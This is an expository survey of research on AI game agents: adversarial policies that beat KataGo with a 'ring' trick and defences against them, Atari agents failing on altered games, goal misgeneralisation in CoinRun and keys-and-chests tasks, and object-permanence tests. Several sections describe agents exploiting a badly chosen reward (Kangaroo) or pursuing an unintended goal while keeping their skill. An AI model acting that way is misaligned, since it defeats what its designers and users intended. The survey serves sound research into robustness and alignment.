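Researchers can look for unknown weaknesses by altering a position slightly and checking whether the program's play collapses. In 2022, Lan and colleagues added two carefully chosen moves to a position, and KataGo then played badly when it had fewer than 50 visits (search simulations) per move. With 800 visits, the added moves hardly changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning, so they hadn't transformed the game. Wang and colleagues object that such positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and here those moves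 implied that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move.

Wang and colleagues attempted the harder task of beating KataGo in complete games using only legal moves. They trained an adversary with a version of AlphaZero's training loop. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random play and faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo, which then searched more and more deeply.

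The first adversary exploited the end of the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the game ends when both players pass, and nobody removes dead stones before counting. The adversary left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed and won. This worked in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last move, its value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5%. But the trick stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move, and Wang and colleagues could block it with a simple rule about when to pass.

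They added that rule and trained a second adversary, which found a much more serious weakness. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and about a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human at about 128 visits. Even with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

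In a typical game analysed by Wang and colleagues, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that eventually joined into a ring. The adversary then spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that would be obvious to any human of its usual strength, and perhaps to someone who had played for a few months. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

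The adversary is a weak Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. So it beats KataGo because of something specific to the way KataGo plays, not because Wang and colleagues found a more efficient way to train a better Go program.

More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all. Given 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600. The fully trained adversary, however, had learned to set its traps further ahead. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games this adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. A move that would save the game was still available in each position, but KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

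### Other programs, and a human attacker

A mistake that only KataGo made could be a quirk of one training run, so Wang and colleagues played the same adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals in all 20 games they played. The adversary won 5 of 142 games against ELF OpenGo and 8 of 132 against Leela Zero. These rates are low, but a beginner would expect to win no games, and the adversary was still predicting its opponents' replies as if it were playing KataGo.

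Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, then studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, the strongest available on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

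Pelrine's wins show that the adversary had found a general method, rather than just memorising exact sequences that KataGo answers badly. A person could understand the method and use it against programs the adversary had never played. In that sense the adversary came closer than KataGo to finding a law, though it is a law about Go programs rather than the game itself.

### Why rings cause trouble

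To find out what goes wrong inside KataGo, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that a ring of stones was complete in one position and broken in the other. They chose changes that kept the best move and the safety of every group the same, and the score changed by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still judged the two positions very differently.

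The team compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. It was fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board that the network computes) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels changed after KataGo trained on ring positions. Their activity didn't change when the team altered a stone in a ring that was already broken. This links the channels to the ring itself, but nobody changed them to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. Wang and colleagues also warn that the error may begin in an earlier layer.

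Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from each stone to the next, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

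Suppose a program counts the liberties of a chain of stones by passing a running total from each stone to the next. If the chain has two ends and three liberties, the total is three when it reaches the far end, which is correct. But if the ends join to form a ring, the total keeps going round and the program counts the same liberties again. The count rises to six, then nine, and a group that is about to be captured looks safe.

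This explains why breaking the ring removes the error even if the group inside is still surrounded. It also explains why small rings, such as the stones around an eye, cause no trouble. A few layers are enough to take in the whole shape, and such shapes are extremely common in training. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt appear in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a more complicated method that avoided double counting would have improved the network's results very little. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

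KataGo's hand-written code already gives the network liberty counts, which is a difficulty for Wu's explanation because it requires the network to compute its own total as well. This is plausible, since a group's survival depends on the liberties it can gain later as well as those it has now, but nobody has found such a calculation inside the network.

### Three attempts at a defence

If rings are too rare in self-play, training on more of them should fix the problem. Wu tried this from December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions of KataGo with a moderate amount of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo with 4,096 visits.

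Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo in the same way. Against the December 2023 network, a new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It led KataGo to give up two stones expecting to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the capture. Another adversary still won with rings. Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 their win rates had fallen to 0% and 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, longer rings and won 56% of games even when KataGo had 65,536 visits.

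Their second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, so rings were no longer rare in its training. KataGo learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time but was still vulnerable to the next one, which usually won with a ring of a different size, in a different place or with a different group inside. These variations make almost no difference to a human, who can answer all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

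The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board without passing information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained this program from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after a mistake in the Flying Dagger opening, which KataGo had learned to handle only with Wu's extra positions. An adversary with further training still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings.

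The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each version.

| Program under attack | Method of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
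| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary could win regularly only when KataGo searched little. The ninth-round adversary did better, but its training, including all the earlier rounds, took about a quarter as much computation as its target's training. The comparison with the transformer is less fair, because that program had trained for a relatively short time and its adversary had used more than four times as much computation in total.

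The transformer's losses are evidence against Wu's explanation insofar as it attributes the misjudgments to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues found an 11×11 ring position in which Black was winning but the transformer, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The losses don't undermine Wu's point that rings are rare, and a transformer could also learn a counting method that fails on them. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

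Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes programs to misjudge rings. A program that plays only copies of itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots, so neither side has much reason to build a ring or learn to attack one. Consistent with this, both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. But the researchers reached their suspicion mainly by elimination. They didn't test whether a program trained without self-play, or against a large and varied population of opponents, would judge rings correctly. The nine-round defence had already added an opponent that played very differently, so if self-play is the cause, adding one new opponent at a time is evidently not enough to fix the problem.

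These results may not hold for the KataGo of 2026. The project began releasing networks with a larger design in May 2024, and Tseng and colleagues did not attack those. The Go champion Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, as the Kyunghyang Shinmun reported, but he received a two-stone handicap, so the match is weak evidence about whether KataGo still misjudges rings.

### Does KataGo lack the concept of a group?

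KataGo may lack the concept of a group. A person who has the concept knows that a ring of stones is a single group and that bending a chain into a ring doesn't give it more liberties. KataGo's evaluation can reverse when a single stone completes the ring, even though nothing that matters in the game has changed. The same error appears in several programs, and training on one kind of ring doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds. Tseng and colleagues conclude that strong Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily.

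That last claim may be too strong. The channels in layer 26 responded to complete rings even before KataGo had trained on any from the adversary. The network's activity distinguished complete rings from broken ones, but its evaluation of their safety was wrong. On Wu's account, those channels might simply be responding to the inflated count, in which case the network has no separate representation of a ring.

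KataGo also judges the life and death of groups better than professionals do in nearly every position that normal play produces, which would be hard to explain if it had no concept of a group. A participant in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggested a more precise description, based on two simple ways to count liberties. One is to count the distinct empty points next to the group. The other is to add up the counts stone by stone, without recording which stones have already contributed. The second needs less memory and gives practically the same answer unless the group forms a large ring. Training that includes almost no large rings therefore does little to favor the first.

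If this is right, KataGo has an abstraction that agrees with the human one almost everywhere in its training data but differs from it elsewhere. One participant in the discussion took this as evidence against the idea that all good learners arrive at the same natural concepts. Another thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and only needed to make it more robust. Their disagreement is partly about words, but the two views lead to different expectations. If KataGo had almost learned the concept, a modest number of examples should have corrected it for rings of every kind, but in the experiments so far they corrected it only for the kinds it had seen.

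The experiments don't show how many examples would be enough. KataGo's nine rounds of defensive training used 282 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with more than 21,000 for its original training. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so the program trained against only a few kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but a human doesn't need a separate lesson for each shape.

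Wang and colleagues' results don't show that humans have fewer blind spots than KataGo, because no human has been tested the same way. Their adversary played about a million games to find one kind of mistake, against a frozen copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses. A real professional would notice after a loss or two and stop falling for the trick. If a professional could be frozen too, the search might well find positions that the professional always misjudges and a computer handles easily.

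Tseng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over for a few moves at the critical moment, would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program. Someone else chooses the moment, so the person doesn't have to know in advance where the program will fail. KataGo and every defended version of it fail this test in ring positions, because an amateur would see what to do almost every time. Professionals rarely make mistakes that nearly any amateur could correct, and they don't repeat the same one game after game.

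Wang and colleagues describe a position that KataGo misplays and that was built by hand, not found by an intensive search. Black has several separate columns of stones and must connect them to win. Black can do this by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them, and otherwise connecting any other pair. A person can follow this method without calculating. KataGo, playing both sides, lost the position as Black 40% of the time, perhaps because Black must answer correctly over many moves and a single mistake loses the game. An expert in Zhou and Riis's sense needs to know how to play this position, even though a champion can do without that knowledge because the position would never arise in a normal game.

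Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprinted news story from July 2024. How often the worst cases occur depends on the opponent. Wu estimates that a dangerous ring comes up in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so KataGo's record showed almost no sign of the problem. KataGo lost nearly every game against an opponent who knew about rings.

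## What happens when a familiar task is changed

The search for KataGo's weakness took about a million games. An easier way to find out whether a program has learned a rule is to take a task it has mastered, change its surface details but keep the rule, and have the program play again without further training. Marcus predicted that deep reinforcement learners would fail such tests.

Video games suit this test because most programs that play Atari games have neither the game's rules nor a tree search to rely on. The main difficulty is deciding which features of a game are superficial. This is usually obvious to the person who changes the game, but nothing in the program's training distinguishes those features from the rest.

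### Breakout with a raised paddle

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then one of the strongest deep reinforcement learning methods, on the ordinary game and tested it on four altered versions. In the first, the paddle was a few pixels higher. The second had a solid wall in the middle of the screen. In the third, the bricks formed a target that vanished when the ball hit it and reappeared elsewhere. The fourth had no bricks, only three balls to keep in play. The ball moved the same way in all of them. Marcus's remarks about Breakout are based on these tests.

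The team compared A3C with its own program, the Schema Network, which learns what happens in the game instead of what to do. It collects short rules about objects, for example that a brick of a certain colour earns a point when the ball hits it. To choose an action, it picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards through the rules to find the actions that would produce it. Because the Schema Network received a list of objects as input, the team also gave one version of A3C extra layers that marked the objects in the picture.

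| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C did badly on the altered games, but Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on the standard one, so we can't tell how much worse it got. It had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari experiments used, so it may never have been very good. The Schema Network also had a built-in advantage, because its rules applied at every point on the screen and so still worked when the paddle was a few pixels higher. The results are good evidence that a program with the law of motion can use it in a new layout, but weaker evidence that training on reward can't find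 such a law.

Another test is fairer to A3C, because both programs trained on the same game until they stopped improving. Hitting a brick earned a point if it was one of six colours and lost a point if it was one of two others, and the bad bricks appeared in random places. The team then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A player who knew which colours earned points would aim for the good side. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, A3C with the object layers 1.6, and A3C with the picture alone −3.8. The scores varied widely from game to game, but A3C did not favour the good side.

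### The wrong paddle in Pong

Pong has two paddles and a ball, and the first player to score 21 points wins. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that an agent could return nearly every shot while largely ignoring the ball. They could see this because they had built agents whose decisions people can read. Such an agent first receives a list of the objects on the screen. It then computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance from one to another, and picks its action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations. The Pong agent's tree chose actions mainly by how far its own paddle was above or below its opponent's.

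The explanation was in the game's code, which makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

To check this, the team made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The readable agents fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. The networks' failure was more surprising because the team's importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a network's choice, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. But the maps couldn't show how the network used information about the ball.

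Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible. So reward is enough to teach an agent to follow the ball if no easier cue is available.

The first agent's rule, "the ball is level with the opponent's paddle", was almost perfectly reliable during training, so it would be a little unfair to call it false. The agent was trained only on Pong, which gave no evidence that this rule would fail before the rules of bouncing did. People have reason to expect that because they have seen many other balls.

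### Atari games made easier

If a change makes a game harder, a lower score may mean only that the game is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making games easier, or at least no harder. They overwrote values in each game's memory as it ran. In their version of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back.

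The team tested agents trained with six methods on 17 games. The agents had practised on the original games for 200 million frames each and had never seen the changed versions. The team also recruited people over the internet and kept the results of 128 of them, on 15 games with one change each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15.

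People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. The agents lost points in most games. Even agents trained with IMPALA, the method whose agents coped best, lost more than half of their score in 10 of the 15. The table shows scores before and after the change for IMPALA, people, and PPO, another common method.

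| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stand still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Pong | Opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
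| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, which is trivial when the cars don't move. Yet agents trained with two of the other methods, DQN and i-DQN, went from about 30 crossings to none when the cars were stopped, possibly because an agent that has learned to wait for cars to pass will wait forever if they never do.

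The comparison with people looks different when one reads the scores themselves and not only the changes in them. Blüml and colleagues measure a change as

((*M*′ − *R*′) − (*M* − *R*)) / |*M* − *R*|,

where *M* and *M*′ are the player's scores before and after the change and *R* and *R*′ are the scores of random play. Random play in Pong scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO therefore went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a fall of 85%. People went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a rise of 55%. After the change, PPO and the people were only about three points apart, and both were losing heavily. IMPALA, which had dropped a little, was still far better than either. Averaged over all the changed games, IMPALA also stayed above the level of expert human players.

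People also had some help. They had 15 minutes to get used to the changed game, whereas the agents could no longer learn. People always played the changed version second, so practice may explain part of their improvement. An instruction page explained the aim of the game and the controls, but an agent has to work out the aim from its score. The sample page for Freeway includes the sentence "All cars are stopped," though participants also had to guess what had changed, so it isn't clear that all of them knew in advance.

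This matters most in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. The agents score zero once the monkeys are gone, which shows that they never learned to rescue the joey, but the original reward had given them little reason to.

The colour changes are easier to interpret because they don't affect the motion or the scoring. In Breakout, PPO's score fell by 99% when the paddle and ball were painted red. In Boxing, all six methods scored between 77 and 99 on the original, and between −7 and −1 after the player turned red. Agents that received a list of objects instead of a picture scored almost as well after such changes. But these agents also failed on most changes to the gameplay, so recognising the objects is only part of the problem.

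This kind of agent can probably learn the changed games. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the same set of games, found that agents trained on the changed versions from the start learned to master them. Agents trained on the original games could not transfer their skill to the changed versions.

Blüml and colleagues conclude, against Silver and colleagues' *Reward is enough*, that reward alone does not produce agents that truly understand a task. But *Reward is enough* only claims that agents will gain the abilities their environment repeatedly requires, and Atari's Pong never requires an agent to look at the ball. This defence saves the hypothesis but makes it less useful for predicting what an agent will do once its environment changes.

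### Patterns with and without a rule

The Atari tests change the surface of a task but keep its rule. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) did roughly the opposite in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, removing the rule while keeping the surface as similar as they could.

The game uses a 7×7 grid of covered tiles, with one red tile already showing. Clicking a tile reveals it as red or blue, and the aim is to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles follow one of eight rules, which produce random 3×3 patterns paired with an exact copy, shapes with mirror symmetry, rectangles, closed loops, branching trees, pyramids, crosses and zigzags. Someone who works out the rule can often tell where the next red tile must be.

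For each rule, the team used a two-step process to make a matching set of boards that no rule had generated. They called these boards metamers, after the term for colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of light.

1. The team trained a small neural network on boards that followed the rule. One tile was missing each time, and the network learned to predict its colour from the other 48. It usually reached an accuracy of 95% to 99%.
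2. They then started with a board of random colours, hid one tile, asked the network how likely it was to be red, and coloured it red with that probability. After doing this for all 49 tiles in turn, they went through the whole board again, 20 times in total.

The finished boards look like slightly broken versions of the originals, such as a pyramid with a ragged edge. The team checked that the new boards had about as many red tiles as the originals, and that neighbouring tiles and rows of three matched in colour about as often. The only significant differences were in how often neighbouring tiles matched in pyramids and symmetrical shapes.

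The team trained a separate agent on each of the 16 sets of boards for two million games, then tested it on boards it had not seen. The agents had a memory, so they could in principle work out a board's structure as they played. Eight hundred people, 50 for each set, played the same test boards with no training beyond a short introduction. Because some boards were harder than others, the team compared every score with that of a simple method that clicks at random next to known red tiles.

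People did better on the boards with a rule than on the metamers, though the difference was not significant for the symmetry rule. The agents generally did better on the metamers, except with rectangles and crosses, where they did better on the boards with the rule. People beat the agents on the boards with every rule but the cross. On the metamers, the agents beat people in seven of the eight sets, although their overall lead was not significant (*p* = 0.34). Three other network designs, including a transformer, also did better on metamers than on boards with a rule.

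The team gave ten people and an agent the same half-finished boards. On a board with mirror symmetry, the agent preferred a tile that had to be blue because of the symmetry, while most people chose one that had to be red. On a board with a copied pattern, half of the people clicked a tile that had to be red because of the copy, while the agent clicked nowhere near the copy. Some agents that had trained on boards with a rule did as well or better on the metamers, which lack the rule, so they had probably not been using it.

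This is the most direct evidence in this area that an agent can succeed at a task generated by a rule without learning the rule. It doesn't show that networks can't learn such rules, and the results for rectangles and crosses suggest that they sometimes do. The method may also be biased, because a neural network made the metamers and they may contain the kinds of regularity that neural networks pick up easily. People may have done badly on them because a shape that is almost a pyramid led them to apply a rule that doesn't hold.

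### The coin at the end of the level

The failed agents described so far mostly played badly. An agent can also keep its skill after a change but use it to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their main example is CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can't memorise them. The coin is the only source of reward, but in training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the team moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

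In a later experiment, from *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a program that moves right and jumps at random, which got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent was stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

In the terms used for board games, the CoinRun agent kept the law of motion but got the law of winning wrong. Langosco and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They say an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment changes, and its goals to understanding the reward.

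They also try to define what it means to pursue a goal, since a program could run to the right by mere habit. Let τ be a record of everything an agent does in a test. They compare two probabilities. One is

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over possible rewards *R*,

which is the chance of seeing that behaviour from an agent that is trying to maximise some reward, where η(*R*) says how plausible each reward is beforehand. The other is the corresponding chance for programs that aren't trying to maximise anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first probability is on average higher than the second. The result depends on which rewards and programs one considers plausible to begin with. The team calculated it for a small grid world. In CoinRun they argue more informally that "move right" explains the behaviour, and report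 further experiments that favour this over "move to the wall".

In another of their tasks, the agent learns to find its way through a maze to a yellow line. The team then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in the training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered, and a person would also have had to guess.

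In a third task, agents collect keys and earn a reward for each chest they open. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always worthwhile. When the team reversed the proportions, the agents often still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

The two kinds of failure carry different risks. An agent that has lost its skill may cause an accident, but one that has kept its skill and has the wrong target can use everything it has learned to reach a state nobody wanted. The second kind of failure may also take longer to notice. Anyone can see within seconds that a Breakout agent is missing the ball, whereas a CoinRun agent runs and jumps expertly until it passes the coin.

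Both kinds of failure differ from the case of the monkeys in Kangaroo, where the agents pursued exactly what the game rewarded and the reward was badly chosen. In CoinRun the reward was correct throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

### What people bring to a new game

Much of what makes people good at these tests comes from outside the game. They know that keys open doors and that ladders are for climbing. Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps by hiding familiar cues in a simple game with platforms and ladders. In one version, objects such as ladders were unrecognisable, with a ladder shown as a plain red shape. In another, the objects looked normal, but textures resembling platforms and ladders filled the empty space, so players could not see where they could walk or climb. People did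 significantly worse in that version than in the original, and about as badly as in the one with unrecognisable objects.

The game's rules were the same in every version, so by the standard applied to the Atari agents, people also depend on how a game looks. But these players were new to the game, whereas the Atari agents had mastered theirs before anything changed. The experiment shows that people need familiar cues to learn a game quickly. It doesn't show that they would lose a skill they already had if the ladders looked different, and the people in the Atari study kept their skill when their games were changed.

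Where people got their knowledge doesn't affect whether a Pong agent has learned how the ball moves. But adults have experience from outside the game, so comparing them with a program trained only on that game is an unfair test of whether learning from reward can ever lead to such knowledge. A better test would give the program more varied experience.

### More varied training

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents became much better at going for the coin if it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level, including the first four fifths, where it had never seen one during training.

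Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region around the corner and gradually made the region larger. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner had stopped being a reliable sign of cheese well before then.

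Training also has to vary the feature that might mislead the agent. The original CoinRun levels put new obstacles in new places, so the agents learned to deal with obstacles anywhere, but they learned nothing about the coin because it never moved. Designers therefore need to know in advance which feature might mislead the agent. They can guess this for a coin, but nobody guessed it for the paddle in Pong, and KataGo's developers had the same difficulty with rings.

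### General models on unfamiliar games

An alternative to guessing is to train on almost everything. General AI models such as GPT and Claude learn from enormous amounts of text, pictures and code, and then through reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a test made up of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

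Unlike an agent trained on one game, general models start such a test with much of the knowledge that Dubey's players relied on, including what keys and doors are for. They can also learn during the game without changing their weights, by trying a control, noting what happened and using the note later. The PPO agents in the Atari tests saw only the last four frames. If the paddle began to behave differently, they could not remember this for more than a moment, let alone work out what had changed.

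A score on *ARC-AGI-3* measures the combined performance of a model and the software around it. A high score is good evidence that the model worked out enough of a new game to win it. Testing whether it had worked out the game's rules would require changing the game after the model had learned it, as Kansky and colleagues did with Breakout.

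## Physical tasks: learned agents, hand-coded agents and children

Object permanence is the understanding that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. A child who has it will look for a toy behind the cushion where it disappeared. The principle is one of the simplest laws of motion, and it holds for every object and hiding place. Even day-old chicks have shown this understanding in experiments. Researchers can therefore give the same tests to learned agents, hand-coded programs and young children, which would be pointless with Go.

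### The Animal-AI environment

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena with Newtonian physics, where researchers recreate tests that psychologists give to animals. The agent has a first-person view and can turn and move forwards or backwards. It earns points by touching green and yellow balls, loses points as time passes, and fails if it enters a red zone. The arena can contain ramps, boxes, and solid or transparent walls.

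In a 2019 competition, developers knew which objects the arena could contain but not which tasks their programs would face. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the 300 tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the entries, most of them deep reinforcement learners (*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, 2022). Children and programs did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were significantly better at taking detours, at working out by elimination where a reward must be, and at finding hidden rewards. Both groups did badly at using tools.

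A program can fail a hidden-ball task because it doesn't represent a ball that is out of sight, or because it can't climb a ramp to reach it. To separate these explanations, each task needs a control with the same layout in which the ball stays in view.

### Cups, holes and rolling balls

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran such a test with three tasks.

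In the cup task, the ball drops into one of three walled enclosures, and the agent must choose which ramp to climb. The ramps lead in but not out, so the agent can't correct a wrong choice. In the control, the walls are transparent or missing. In the grid task, the agent stands on a large ramp and watches the ball fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. The agent then has to go down and drop into the same hole. In the control, the holes are shallow, so the ball stays visible.

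An agent could pass both tasks by going to where it last saw the ball and searching from there, without understanding that the ball still exists. The rolling-ball task is designed to prevent this. While the agent is frozen, the ball rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions the lights go out while the ball is still equally far from both sides, so returning to where the agent last saw it doesn't help. The agent has to infer the ball's position from its direction, or from only one wall being large enough to hide it. In the control, the ball ends up in plain view. Going behind the largest wall would often work in the rolling-ball task, but it fails with the cups, whose walls are equally wide, and with the grid, which has no walls.

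Thirty children aged 4 to 7 played 51 tasks each. The programs played about 4,200, including a set of basic tasks such as going round a wall. There were four kinds of program:

- Random agents moved without regard to what they saw.
- A hand-coded agent followed a few rules: approach a visible ball, turn away from red zones, and go round walls. It had no memory of balls it could no longer see.
- Five agents learned with PPO, one of the methods in the Atari tests, which adjusts the agent's choices directly.
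- Five agents learned with Dreamer-v3, which also trains a network to predict what will happen next. A Dreamer agent therefore learns its own approximate law of motion.

The five agents of each type differed in their training. PPO 1 and Dreamer 1 trained only on the basic tasks, PPO 3 and Dreamer 3 also on all the controls, and PPO 4 and Dreamer 4 on samples of both the controls and the hidden-ball tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

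| Player | Basic | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Rolling, visible | Rolling, hidden | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0 | 28.3 | 0 | 11.6 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 | 20.2 |
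| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 | 15.3 |
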